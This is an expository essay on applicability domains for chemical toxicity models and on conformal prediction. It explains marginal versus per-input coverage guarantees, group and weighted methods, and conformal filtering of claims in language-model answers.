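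Chemists can handle known cliffs with rules that exclude particular arrangements of atoms. They can write these rules only after someone has discovered the mechanism, usually because an earlier prediction failed. Metabolism causes a similar problem. The body can turn 1,4-dihydroxybenzene into a more reactive compound called a quinone, so the molecule that does the damage is not the one in the model. According to the OECD, such cases are usually the hardest to identify in advance.

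Whether two compounds count as similar also depends on how they are described. A common measure, Tanimoto similarity, divides the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number that appear in either. If ten features on a list appear in at least one of the molecules and eight of those appear in both, the similarity is 0.8. A more detailed list, also correct, might include 60 features that appear in at least one molecule and 24 that appear in both, giving 0.4. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) compared several such descriptions and found that a new one was the best at identifying low-error predictions in five of seven tasks.

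The best description may also depend on the property being predicted. Phenols and anilines belong to different chemical classes, but a single model can predict how toxic both are to fish, provided that they contain no more reactive groups. They don't belong together when predicting mutations, because anilines are aromatic amines, which often cause mutations, and phenols don't. This is the reference class problem again, but chemists have an advantage over the radiologist with the portable X-ray because they often know something about mechanism, which gives them a reason to prefer one grouping to another.

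The cutoffs are conventions too. No theory implies that a model can safely predict a compound with 2.9 times the average leverage but not one with 3.1 times. The OECD sets no thresholds in its 2023 framework because scientists have not agreed on any and the right ones depend on the property being predicted and the purpose of the prediction.

Even a perfect domain check would show only that the validated average error rate applies. The error rate for compounds near the edge of the domain may be much higher than that average, as it was for the unusual questions in the opening example.

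### A local error rate instead of a verdict

Chemists could estimate the model's error rate for a new compound instead of classifying the compound as inside or outside the model's domain. Suppose a laboratory kept 500 compounds out of training. It sorts them by ensemble disagreement into ten groups of 50 and records how often the model was wrong in each group. If the model misclassified five compounds in one group, a new compound with a similar level of disagreement gets an estimated error rate of 10%.

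The user can then set the cutoff according to how serious a mistake would be. A company choosing which of a million compounds to synthesise might accept an error rate of 30%, while a regulator deciding whether to waive a safety test might insist on less than 5%. A fixed limit on leverage would treat the two decisions alike. The OECD's framework already partly allows for such differences, since assessors grade the uncertainty of each prediction as low, medium or high and may accept lower reliability when someone is only screening a database.

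However, local estimates need more data. With five errors in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 21%, so the regulator couldn't be confident of meeting a 5% limit even in a group with a somewhat better record. Larger groups would give narrower intervals, but their members would resemble the new compound less. Activity cliffs also remain a problem, because a compound on a cliff may fall into a group where nearly all the others are easy to predict.

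The estimate also has no basis where the laboratory has no held-out compounds. If the highest level of disagreement among the 500 is 1.2 and the new compound's is 4, any error rate given for it is an extrapolation, because nobody has tested anything like it. A yes-or-no boundary is still useful there. It is probably best to give a local error rate wherever there are enough tested compounds to estimate one, and to abstain elsewhere. The OECD likewise advises setting aside predictions for compounds clearly outside the domain unless there is a good justification for using them, such as a test being technically impossible.

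### Do domain checks work for text and agents?

Chemists have descriptors that many laboratories use and software can compute, but nothing comparable exists for a legal question or a request to fix a program. Schultz and colleagues tested their density method only on tables of numbers. They suggest that one might extend it to text or images by applying it to the internal representation that a neural network computes from each input, but they have not tried this.

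Such representations often contain a thousand numbers or more, and density estimates become less accurate as the number of features grows. On one of their datasets, Schultz and colleagues found F1 scores about 0.09 lower with larger sets of up to 1,000 features than with 25 or 50. This loss is modest, so the number of features may not be the main obstacle.

Text has activity cliffs too. "Which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?" differ by one word and have opposite answers. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg in a question about a dose could matter just as much. If a representation places two such questions close together, one will look well tested because the other was.

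Users of a commercial language model also usually can't see its training data, so they can't measure how far a new question is from it. They could instead measure how far the question is from those in a published test. This may even be a better way to judge whether the test results apply to the new question, since testers have recorded the model's errors on the test questions.

An agent's task is even harder to describe. The same request to book a flight may come on two different days, but the booking site may have changed its layout in between. The agent's own actions also create new inputs. If it opens the wrong page at the third step, it may face a situation unlike any in the test, even though the original request was typical. A check at the start would miss this, so someone would have to repeat the check during the run.

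Disagreement between models or between repeated answers is easier to apply to language models, because nobody has to choose descriptors, but whether it predicts their errors is a separate empirical question. The OECD's separation of the model from the prediction also applies outside chemistry. Suppose a company wants an agent to repair its old payroll software. It could run the agent on 30 past repairs whose correct results it knows. If the agent failed on three, the local error rate would be 10%, with an interval from about 3% to 26%. Someone would still have to decide which past repairs resemble the next one, by the age of the code, the size of the change or the number of files involved, and test which of these features affect the agent's errors.

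## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and why not for each input?

A chemist who has kept some compounds out of training can also use them to put a margin of error around each new prediction, and can prove how often the margin will be wide enough. The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s. The proof holds for any model, however bad, and assumes only that the data are exchangeable. But this probability is an average over inputs, and several theorems show that no method can give a useful guarantee for each input without assuming more.

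The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose the chemist wants to predict log LC50, the measure of toxicity to fish, and will accept a 10% error rate.

1. Fit a model to one set of compounds.
2. Use the model to predict the toxicity of 99 other compounds that someone has already tested. These are the calibration items. Score each one by the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.8.
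4. For a new compound, output every value whose score would be no larger than the cutoff. If the model predicts −3.6, the output is the interval from −4.4 to −2.8.

With n calibration items and an error allowance of α, the cutoff is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With eight items and an allowance of 10%, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to output every possible value.

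For a system that chooses between diagnoses, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the system gives to each diagnosis, instead of a distance. If the system gives pneumonia 0.70, heart failure 0.25 and neither 0.05, the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.8, the output is the set containing pneumonia and heart failure.

### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the output contains the right answer. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) gives the standard proof, which is based on ranking scores. Here, the scores are the 99 calibration scores and the score that the new compound's true toxicity would get. For simplicity, we assume that no two are equal. If all 100 compounds are exchangeable and the model is already fixed, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

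If the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100, at most 89 calibration scores are below it. The cutoff is the 90th smallest calibration score, so it is above the new score, and the interval contains the true value. If the new score is among the ten largest, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, so the cutoff is too, and the interval misses the true value. The coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. With n calibration scores and a target coverage of 1 − α, the coverage is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can raise the coverage but not lower it.

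The method can also be seen as a test of each possible value. Suppose the chemist asks whether the new compound's log LC50 could be −5.0. If it were, the model's error would be 1.4. If only two of the 99 calibration errors are at least that large, the rank-based probability of such an error is (2 + 1)/100, or 3%. This is below the 10% allowance, so the method excludes −5.0.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration items, which raises the cutoff. If the cutoff were 3 instead of 0.8, the interval would run from −6.6 to −0.6. It would still have 90% coverage, but the chemist would learn very little from it.

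The proof depends on keeping the calibration items out of the model. If the chemist had fitted the model to them, their errors would tend to be smaller than the error on a new compound, and the cutoff would be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which someone has two finished models and uses whichever did better on the calibration items. The guarantee no longer applies to the chosen model, because the calibration errors helped to select it.

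### What 90% coverage allows

Suppose nine tenths of compounds poison fish in the ordinary way and the rest are more reactive. The chemist's margin of 0.8 might be wide enough for 95% of the ordinary compounds and only 45% of the reactive ones. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%, as guaranteed.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a likely range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, and 95% of these ranges are right. The ranges could still all be wrong for patients under 25 if the doctor is right often enough about everyone else, so the 95% rate would not reassure a young patient.

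Such differences occur in practice. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested the method on 4,601 emails with an error allowance of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the average error rate was 5.75%, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Users can't tell which of these rates applies to a new message, since they are using the system to find out whether it is spam. They can count its dollar signs, though, and the error rate was 6.70% for messages with few of them and 2.86% for messages with many.

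The unevenness may come from the choice of score and not from the inputs. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input x and the answer y are independent standard normal variables. Knowing x doesn't help predict y, so no input is harder than any other, and the sensible output is −1.64 to 1.64 for every x. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the points (x, y) is a disc of radius 2.15. Used as a prediction method, the disc has 97% coverage at x = 0 and 56% at x = 2. For the roughly 3% of inputs farther than 2.15 from zero, the output is empty and the coverage is zero.

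### Three readings of "90%"

A user could interpret "90% coverage" in at least three ways, and split conformal prediction guarantees only the weakest outright.

The proof averages over repeated draws of both the calibration data and the new input. If many chemists each collected 99 calibration compounds and then predicted one new compound, on average 90% of them would get an interval that contains the true value.

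In practice, a chemist collects one calibration set and uses it for thousands of predictions. The share of those predictions that will be right depends on which compounds happened to be in the calibration set. If the 99 compounds were easy, the cutoff is too low for all the later ones. When the compounds are independent draws from one population, and not merely exchangeable, this share follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The share has a 46% chance of being below 90% and a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 9,999 calibration compounds, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

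A cautious chemist can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a stricter error rate. According to a formula of Vovk's, a chemist who has 1,000 calibration items and sets the allowed error rate to 6.1% can be 95% sure that the long-run error rate will be at most 10%. The formula is crude, and an exact calculation permits a slightly higher setting.

According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), nobody had yet proved a comparable result for any assumption-free method other than split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction, an older version, uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which this method's outputs are never right on close to 10% of large datasets, even though they can still be right 90% of the time on average over datasets. The score is contrived, and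 full conformal prediction may well behave better with ordinary scores, but the first reading evidently doesn't imply the second.

The patient in the doctor's office wants the third reading, 90% for this input. In symbols, with X for the input, Y for the right answer and C(X) for the output, the requirement is

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every population and almost every value x, where "almost" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. This is a conditional guarantee at its limit, whereas the one proved above is marginal.

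Even here, the probability averages over the calibration sets that the chemist might have drawn. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) considers a stricter version that holds both the input and the calibration data fixed, so that only the answer can vary. If the input has just one possible right answer, the output either contains it or doesn't, so coverage is either 0% or 100%, and a requirement of at least 90% becomes a requirement of 100%.

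### Why nobody can guarantee 90% at each input

The third reading is easy to achieve for some inputs. If a hospital recorded only whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, it could calibrate the method separately for the two types and guarantee 90% for both, because each value of the input occurs many times in the calibration data. But statisticians treat a finely measured quantity such as log Kow as continuous, meaning that each exact value has a probability of zero, so the calibration data will not contain another compound with the same value.

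Lei and Wasserman, and also Vovk, proved that, for continuous inputs, any method that guarantees coverage at each input in every population must return uselessly large outputs. If the answer is a number, the output has infinite length at least 90% of the time. If the answer is one of ten diagnoses, the output contains at least nine of them on average.

A trivial method meets the requirement by ignoring the data and outputting every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret the theorem to mean that no method can improve on this. The theorem also rules out a method that gives short intervals for well-behaved populations and long ones only for strange populations, because a method that has to be valid for the strange populations will give useless outputs for all the continuous ones.

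The proof works because a finite dataset can't rule out odd behaviour in a tiny region. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, and the chemist runs it on 1,000 compounds and asks about a new one, x. Suppose also that there is a second population, identical to the one the chemist's compounds came from, except that one draw in a billion produces x with some absurd toxicity y. The chance that any of 1,000 compounds would be one of these rare draws is at most one in a million. The method will almost always receive the same data from either population, so its output for x will almost always be the same too.

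In the second population, however, a compound identical to x always has toxicity y, since the ordinary draws never produce x exactly. The guarantee then requires the output for x to include y at least 90% of the time, so in the first population it must include y at least 89.9999% of the time. Making the rare source even rarer raises this minimum to 90%. Since y could have been any number, the output must include each number at least 90% of the time, which is impossible for intervals of reasonable length.

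In their own proof, Lei and Wasserman change the population throughout a tiny interval around x, rather than at a single point, and spread the answers there over an enormous range. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility from the theory of statistical tests.

The argument requires only that the data can't rule out the absurd value y, not that anyone believe y is likely. Chemists have met milder versions of this problem at activity cliffs, where similar molecules behave very differently. For example, tests of every other member of acrolein's family would have given no sign of acrolein's unusual toxicity.

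Questions put to a language model are not strictly continuous, since two people can type the same words, but the argument only needs the input to be rare. Suppose a question accounts for one in a million user questions, and a method has 1,000 calibration items. Changing the right answer to that question would affect the calibration data at most one time in a thousand. To guarantee 90% coverage for that question, the method must therefore include each possible answer in its output at least 89.9% of the time.

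### Are large groups any easier?

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was achievable. A doctor might accept intervals that could be wrong for a few unusual patients, as long as they had 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population. Groups of that size will appear in the data.

A crude way to do this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, so that only 0.5% of the intervals miss. Even if all the misses fell in one group that made up 5% of patients, the error rate in that group would be 0.5/5, or 10%. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population.

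The crude way turns out to be essentially the best. For continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues proved that the average length of the intervals must be at least the minimum, over values of c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(q) is the shortest average length that would give an overall coverage of q to someone who knew the population exactly. At c = 1, the expression is simply L(99.5%). Smaller values of c correspond to using still longer intervals and, to compensate, returning nothing for some patients at random.

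Suppose the errors of the chemist's model follow a normal distribution with the same spread for all compounds. An overall coverage of 90% requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations, and 99.5% requires 2.81. The minimum is then at c = 1, so the margin has to grow from 0.8 to about 1.37. On the original scale, the range widens from within a factor of 6 of the predicted lethal concentration to within a factor of 23. The method would also need at least 199 calibration items, because with fewer, the rank given by the cutoff formula is higher than the number of scores.

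The extra width is unnecessary in this population. The errors have the same spread everywhere, so the original margin of 0.8 already had 90% coverage in every group. The chemist still has to use the wider margin, because the data can't rule out differences between groups.

The requirement makes intervals so long because it applies to every group, including groups that nobody could identify beforehand. For example, in a list of a billion compounds with their toxicities, the 5% whose toxicity is furthest from what one would expect count as a group. No two compounds are identical, so these 50 million can be specified by their structures alone. A sample of 1,000 compounds looks the same whether it comes from this list or from the population behind it, so a method with the guarantee must have 90% coverage among the 5% most extreme results. Intervals long enough for that will also contain practically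 all of the other 95%, which brings overall coverage to about 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 99.5%.

A patient would hardly care about such a group. Barber and colleagues show that restricting the guarantee to a limited collection of groups, such as age bands, makes useful intervals possible again.

### What assumptions can buy

These theorems rule out guarantees that have to hold for every population. They don't imply that coverage is uneven. The chemist's intervals may well have 90% coverage for each compound, as they do when the errors have the same spread everywhere. But the chemist can't establish this from the data alone.

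Some weaker guarantees need no further assumptions. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) uses two standard inequalities to limit how often the coverage at an input can be poor. By Markov's inequality, if the error rate averages 10%, at most a third of inputs can have an error rate of 30% or more. Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter limit if we know how much the coverage varies between inputs, which Colombo shows how to estimate from data. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, at most 6% of inputs can have an error rate of 30% or more. Both inequalities limit only the share of inputs with poor coverage, so a chemist with one compound can't tell from them whether that compound is one of those inputs.

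A guarantee for the compound itself requires an assumption about the population. The oldest example is the straight-line model with normally distributed errors. In the earlier example with 20 compounds, the leverage formula gives 90% intervals of ±1.80s at a log Kow of 4 and ±2.24s at 8, where s is the estimated spread of the errors. If the assumptions hold, the intervals are finite and their coverage is exactly 90% at both values. If the relationship stops being linear before 8, the coverage there could be close to zero.

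A less demanding assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. This excludes the isolated spike in the impossibility proof. Lei and Wasserman constructed intervals that have marginal coverage for any population. If the population is smooth enough, the intervals also approach the desired coverage at each input as the dataset grows. Lei and Wasserman don't claim that coverage at each input is right for any particular amount of data, and they warn that the method is unsuitable when there are many features.

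*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, for a similar method, the error in coverage at a given input shrinks in proportion to (log n/n)^(s/(2s + d)), where n is the number of calibration items, d is the number of features, and s measures smoothness. If s = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the error requires 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

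The user may also need to know how smooth the population is. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) describes a result like this for the related problem of estimating the average answer at each input. Short confidence intervals are possible there if the degree of smoothness is known in advance, but no method can achieve the same lengths by estimating the smoothness from the data. So a chemist who wants to claim 90% for one compound has to argue from chemistry, and not only from the calibration results, that nothing changes abruptly among similar compounds.

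## How much closer to a single input can a statistical guarantee come?

A chemist with no such argument can still get a more specific guarantee than an average over all compounds. The impossibility theorems rule out useful guarantees that hold for every input or for every large group, but guarantees are still possible for groups named in advance. The methods below all still use scores and a cutoff, but they differ in which inputs they average over. A narrower average needs more calibration data.

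### Separate calibration for fixed groups

Separate calibration for portable and fixed X-ray machines is an example of what Vovk and colleagues named Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group gets its own cutoff, and the only assumption is exchangeability within each group.

The groups can also depend on the right answer. In Vovk's test on emails, which allowed a 5% error rate, the actual rate was much higher for spam than for legitimate messages. A filter can instead compare a new message's score for the label "spam" with the scores of known spam, and its score for "legitimate" with those of known legitimate messages. The error rate is then at most 5% for each kind, even though nobody knows which kind the new message is.

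Suppose the hospital has 2,000 calibration images with the same mix as in its earlier test, and half of the patients in each group are women. The table shows the effect of narrowing the groups. The last column gives the standard deviation of long-run coverage across possible calibration sets.

| Group | Calibration images | Target | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2,000 | 90% | 0.7 points |
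| Patients under 30 | 300 | 90% | 1.7 points |
| Portable machines | 160 | 90% | 2.4 points |
| Portable machines, women | 80 | 90% | 3.3 points |
| Portable machines, under 30 | 2 | 90% | None: the output is always every diagnosis |

The last group has fewer than the nine images needed for a 90% target. Only 0.12% of images are of young patients on portable machines, so the hospital would need about 7,500 calibration images to expect nine from this group.

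### Groups that overlap

Mondrian prediction requires groups that don't overlap, but the 24-year-old with the portable X-ray belongs to two groups. Barber and colleagues suggest calculating a cutoff for each group, with a slightly stricter rank than usual, and using the largest that applies. If the cutoffs are 0.92 for portable images and 0.75 for patients under 30, the cutoff for the new image is 0.92. Its output then contains every diagnosis that the system gives a probability of at least 8%. Coverage is at least 90% in both groups, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

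*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaced the separate cutoffs with one formula fitted to all the calibration data. The formula might start at 0.80 for older patients on fixed machines, add 0.12 for a portable machine and subtract 0.05 for a patient under 30. The new image would get a cutoff of 0.87.

The method fits these numbers by quantile regression. Each calibration image with score S and cutoff g adds a penalty of 0.9(S − g) if the score is above the cutoff, and 0.1(g − S) if it is below. A tiny increase in the amount added for portable machines raises the total penalty by 0.1 times that increase for each portable image already covered, and lowers it by 0.9 times that increase for each one missed. At the minimum these effects balance, which happens when nine portable images are covered for every one missed. The same argument applies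 to young patients. The method also includes the new image in the fit, trying each possible score for it, so the new image is as likely as any other portable image to be among those missed.

For any finite list of groups, coverage in each group G is at least 90%. If the scores vary continuously, it is at most

90% + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × P(G)),

where n is the number of calibration items and P(G) is the group's share of the population. With three groups (all images, portable images and young patients), the excess is at most 1.9 percentage points for portable images and 1.0 for young patients. If the hospital adds young patients on portable machines as a fourth group, the formula allows an excess of 167 points for it. The lower limit of 90% still holds, but the output may again have to contain every diagnosis.

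Without that fourth group, nothing guarantees coverage for the 24-year-old's combination of features. The output could be wrong for every young patient with a portable X-ray, if coverage was just over 91% for the other portable images and for the other young patients. The figure of 0.87 assumes that the two effects add together, and two images aren't enough to confirm that.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups defined by both the input and the right answer, and to groups that an item belongs to only partly. It proves that, for a single calibrated system, the error in a group's coverage shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the average number of calibration items per group. No method can improve on that rate, so halving the error takes four times as much calibration data.

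### Weights instead of groups

Group membership is a weight of 1 or 0, but Gibbs and colleagues also allow weights in between. They tested this by predicting violent crime rates in US communities from features such as income and racial make-up. They used 650 communities for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. One weight was the share of residents who are Black, so a community with twice the share counted twice as much. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% only for the unweighted average, while the new method also reached it when communities were weighted by their share of each of the four racial categories. The new method also improved coverage in the communities with the highest share of each category, although the researchers had not specified those communities as groups.

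Adding more weights can make the method perform worse. In a simulation where no feature was connected with the answer, Gibbs and colleagues found that including more features made the prediction sets larger and the worst coverage errors worse. With more features than calibration items, the formula can match every score exactly, and the prediction set always contains every possible answer. A penalty on complicated formulas avoids this, but the guarantee is then no longer exactly 90%. The method does, however, estimate the coverage for each weight. In the crime data, the estimated coverage was too low for communities with older populations, and at two locations the estimates agreed closely with the measured coverage. Each of these local figures averaged over the equivalent of about 275 of the 694 test communities, so it was still far from describing a single community.

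When the change in the mix of inputs is known, correcting for it takes only one set of weights. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration item by how common such inputs are in use relative to the test. In the help desk example, unusual questions rise from 10% to 50%, so each one gets a weight of 5. Each routine question gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The cutoff is then the weighted 90th percentile of the scores. This restores 90% coverage at the help desk if the weights are right and the relationship between questions and correct answers hasn't changed.

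Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They resampled the test data to create a shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Average coverage fell to 82.2% without weights and returned to 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage also varied more between trials when weights were used, because a few heavily weighted items largely determine the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an item's weight. If the help desk calibrates on 900 routine and 100 unusual questions, the effective sample size is about 360.

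The rule has a theoretical basis. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that errors in coverage shrink with the square root of the number of calibration items if and only if the average squared weight is finite. For the help desk, that average is 2.78, and 1,000/2.78 is 360. If the average is infinite because a few kinds of input are vastly more common in use, halving the error can take eight times as much data instead of four. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a lower bound showing that the need for extra data comes from the shift itself.

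The help desk can estimate the weights from a log of its questions, without knowing the right answers. If it knows only how the mix of groups has changed, it can use the approach in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024), which has a guarantee for that case. Weights can't help with kinds of question missing from the test. Kinds that were rare in the test are also a problem, because the method assigns the new question's own weight to an infinite score. If that weight is more than a tenth of the total, the method outputs every possible answer.

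### Weighting towards the new input

A chemist who doesn't want to define groups could give more weight to calibration compounds that resemble the new one, but the guarantee can then fail even on average. The weights produce a cutoff suited to those similar compounds, which may be easier or harder to predict than the new one.

*Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) solves this by adding randomness. The method picks a random point near the new compound and centres the weights there. Given only this point, the new compound is distributed like a draw from the population reweighted towards it. This is a shift with known weights, so the method of Tibshirani and colleagues applies, and average coverage is at least 90% for any population.

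The method also has a guarantee for neighbourhoods. Suppose it gives equal weight to everything within a distance h of the random point, and inputs are spread evenly. For a ball of radius r in a space of d features, coverage falls short of 90% by at most

1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d.

The shortfall comes from inputs near the ball's edge, where some calibration items lie outside the ball. For patients aged 40 to 50, r is five years. If h is 0.05 years, or 18 days, the shortfall is at most two percentage points, so coverage is at least 88%. With ten features and the same ratio of h to r, the guaranteed coverage drops to 72%.

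Such a narrow window needs a lot of data. If 10,000 calibration patients are spread evenly between the ages of 0 and 100, about ten will fall inside it. A third of new patients will by chance have fewer than nine calibration patients in their window, and will get infinitely long intervals. In simulations with 2,000 calibration items and one feature, Hore and Barber found that narrow windows adapted well to local noise but made intervals too long where data were sparse. Wide windows behaved much like ordinary conformal prediction. Another drawback is that the method is random, so a patient who asks twice may get two different intervals.

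### Limiting how unevenly errors fall

Lee and Ren control how much error rates vary across neighbourhoods. Let a be the error rate in a neighbourhood picked at random. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the average of a at or below 10%. Lee and Ren keep the average of aᵏ at or below 0.1ᵏ, where a larger k penalises high error rates more heavily. The probability that a neighbourhood has an error rate of 20% or more is then at most (0.1/0.2)ᵏ, which is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

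To estimate the average of a², the method draws many random neighbourhoods and assigns two calibration items to each. If the error rate in a neighbourhood is a, two independent items from it will both be missed with probability a². The method raises the cutoff until the weighted rate of double misses is at most 1%. A larger k requires k items per neighbourhood and a much lower rate of joint misses. This takes at least roughly 200 calibration items for k = 2 and 500,000 for k = 5. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes.

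Lee and Ren's method uses the same cutoff for every input, so it protects difficult regions by enlarging the sets everywhere. In one simulation, the answers were five times as noisy for a fifth of the inputs. With a crude score, ordinary conformal prediction's error rate was much too high for some inputs, and Lee and Ren's method lowered it by widening the intervals. With a score that tracked the noise, the two methods gave similar intervals. A better score may therefore help the user more than a stronger guarantee.

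### Who chooses the groups?

The amount of data limits how many groups a method can protect. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. The collection of all balls in a space of ten features has a VC dimension of 11. Useful intervals are possible when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration items in the smallest groups, but when it is more than about twice the total number of calibration items, no method can do much better than demanding very high coverage overall.

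Statistics can't determine which collection of groups to use when the collections are the same size. Suppose one hospital guarantees coverage only within each of the two machine types, and another only within each age band. The first uses a cutoff of 0.92 for the new X-ray, and the second uses 0.75. If the system gives heart failure a probability of 15%, the first hospital's output includes it and the second's doesn't. Both can truthfully promise 90% coverage. Choosing the groups means choosing reference classes, and the radiologist still needs a medical reason to prefer one set.

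Gibbs and colleagues accept that practitioners may disagree with their selections, and recommend using knowledge of the subject. They also show that part of the selection can be automated. In an experiment on microscope images of cells, they trained a model to guess which laboratory experiment each image came from, and used its guesses as weights. This largely evened out coverage across experiments and cell types, but people had already decided that differences between experiments mattered. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the relevant class of shifts was hard to define for corrupted photographs and wildlife pictures, so its tests of the Gibbs method used a very general class.

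### Multicalibration

The matching idea for predicted probabilities is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, as in Dawid's test of weather forecasters. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group on a list, and for every probability the model gives:

P(event | input in G, prediction = v) ≈ v.

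Suppose a system assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 800 are right. It gets 450 of 500 legal questions right and 350 of 500 medical ones. The 80% is correct overall but should be 90% for the legal questions and 70% for the medical ones. An algorithm can search for such gaps and correct them one at a time. Each correction lowers the squared error, as in the procedure that Roth and colleagues use to reconcile two models, so the process must end.

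Multiaccuracy, a weaker version of multicalibration, requires only that the average prediction be right in each group. If every medical answer has a 70% chance of being right, a system that assigns 90% to half of them and 50% to the other half is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues applies the multiaccuracy condition to coverage.

Multicalibration has the same limits as the other methods. With 20 groups and ten levels of confidence, there are 200 averages to check, some of them based on very few cases. If a person belongs to a group that isn't on the list, multicalibration gives no assurance about that group.

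### Removing claims from a language model's answer

A language model's answer may contain a dozen claims, so listing every possible answer would not be useful. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead splits an answer into separate claims, gives each one a confidence score, and deletes the doubtful ones. The score can reflect, for example, how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question several times.

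People first check the claims in a set of calibration answers. Each answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, and the method deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is at or below the cutoff. By the ranking argument, the method has at least a 90% chance of deleting the new answer's highest-confidence false claim, in which case only true claims remain. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, and achieved correctness rates of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output.

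An answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, so the 90% means little unless one also knows how much text remains. It is also an average over questions, so the rate can be much lower for some subjects. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), Liu and Wu found that standard methods worked across a whole dataset of biographies but failed for some subgroups, such as those defined by the subject's sex. Methods that took the subgroups into account improved the results within them and kept the overall guarantee.

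In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the cutoff for keeping a claim depend on features of the prompt. A 90% target might delete nearly all of an answer on a difficult topic, so their method can also issue a weaker guarantee for that prompt and keep more of the answer. They also train the confidence score to preserve more claims. They applied the method to biographies and medical questions. A user who sees "70%" on one answer and "95%" on another learns more than one who sees "90%" on both, although each figure still describes a population of similar prompts.

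Deleting claims one by one doesn't work for a proof, because a remaining step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) maps which steps support which others and keeps a step only if the steps it depends on are also kept. On mathematics problems, this method reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. The share of claims kept depends on the model and the confidence score, so newer models may do better. The correctness rate depends on how accurately people or programs checked the calibration answers, because any false claim they missed counts as true.

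### Real users, new models and adversaries

All these guarantees need the calibration items to be exchangeable with the new one, at least after weighting. Ordinary users break this assumption by asking a different mix of questions, which weights can correct. They also ask follow-up questions, so 1,000 calibration questions from 100 conversations contain less information than 1,000 separate ones. A developer can treat each conversation as one item, which leaves 100 items. Weights can't correct for changes in the right answers. After an election, for example, the calibration data may contain the wrong answer to "Who is the prime minister?"

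Changing the model is a more basic problem. Suppose a company sets its filter to delete claims with a confidence below 0.85, then installs a new model that gives its false claims a confidence of 0.9. The old cutoff no longer has any guarantee. The company can reuse its calibration questions, but each time the model changes, someone has to check the new model's answers to them and recalibrate the cutoff.

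An attacker can look for inputs on which the method fails. If the filter leaves a false claim in one answer in ten, an attacker who finds a question that gets such an answer can keep asking it, and the error rate on the attacker's questions will be close to 100%. Group guarantees don't prevent this, because the attacker can search within a group. If nobody could make any input more than ten times as common as it was in the calibration population, an average error rate of 1% could rise to at most 10%. But a public chatbot has no such limit, since anyone can ask the same question repeatedly.

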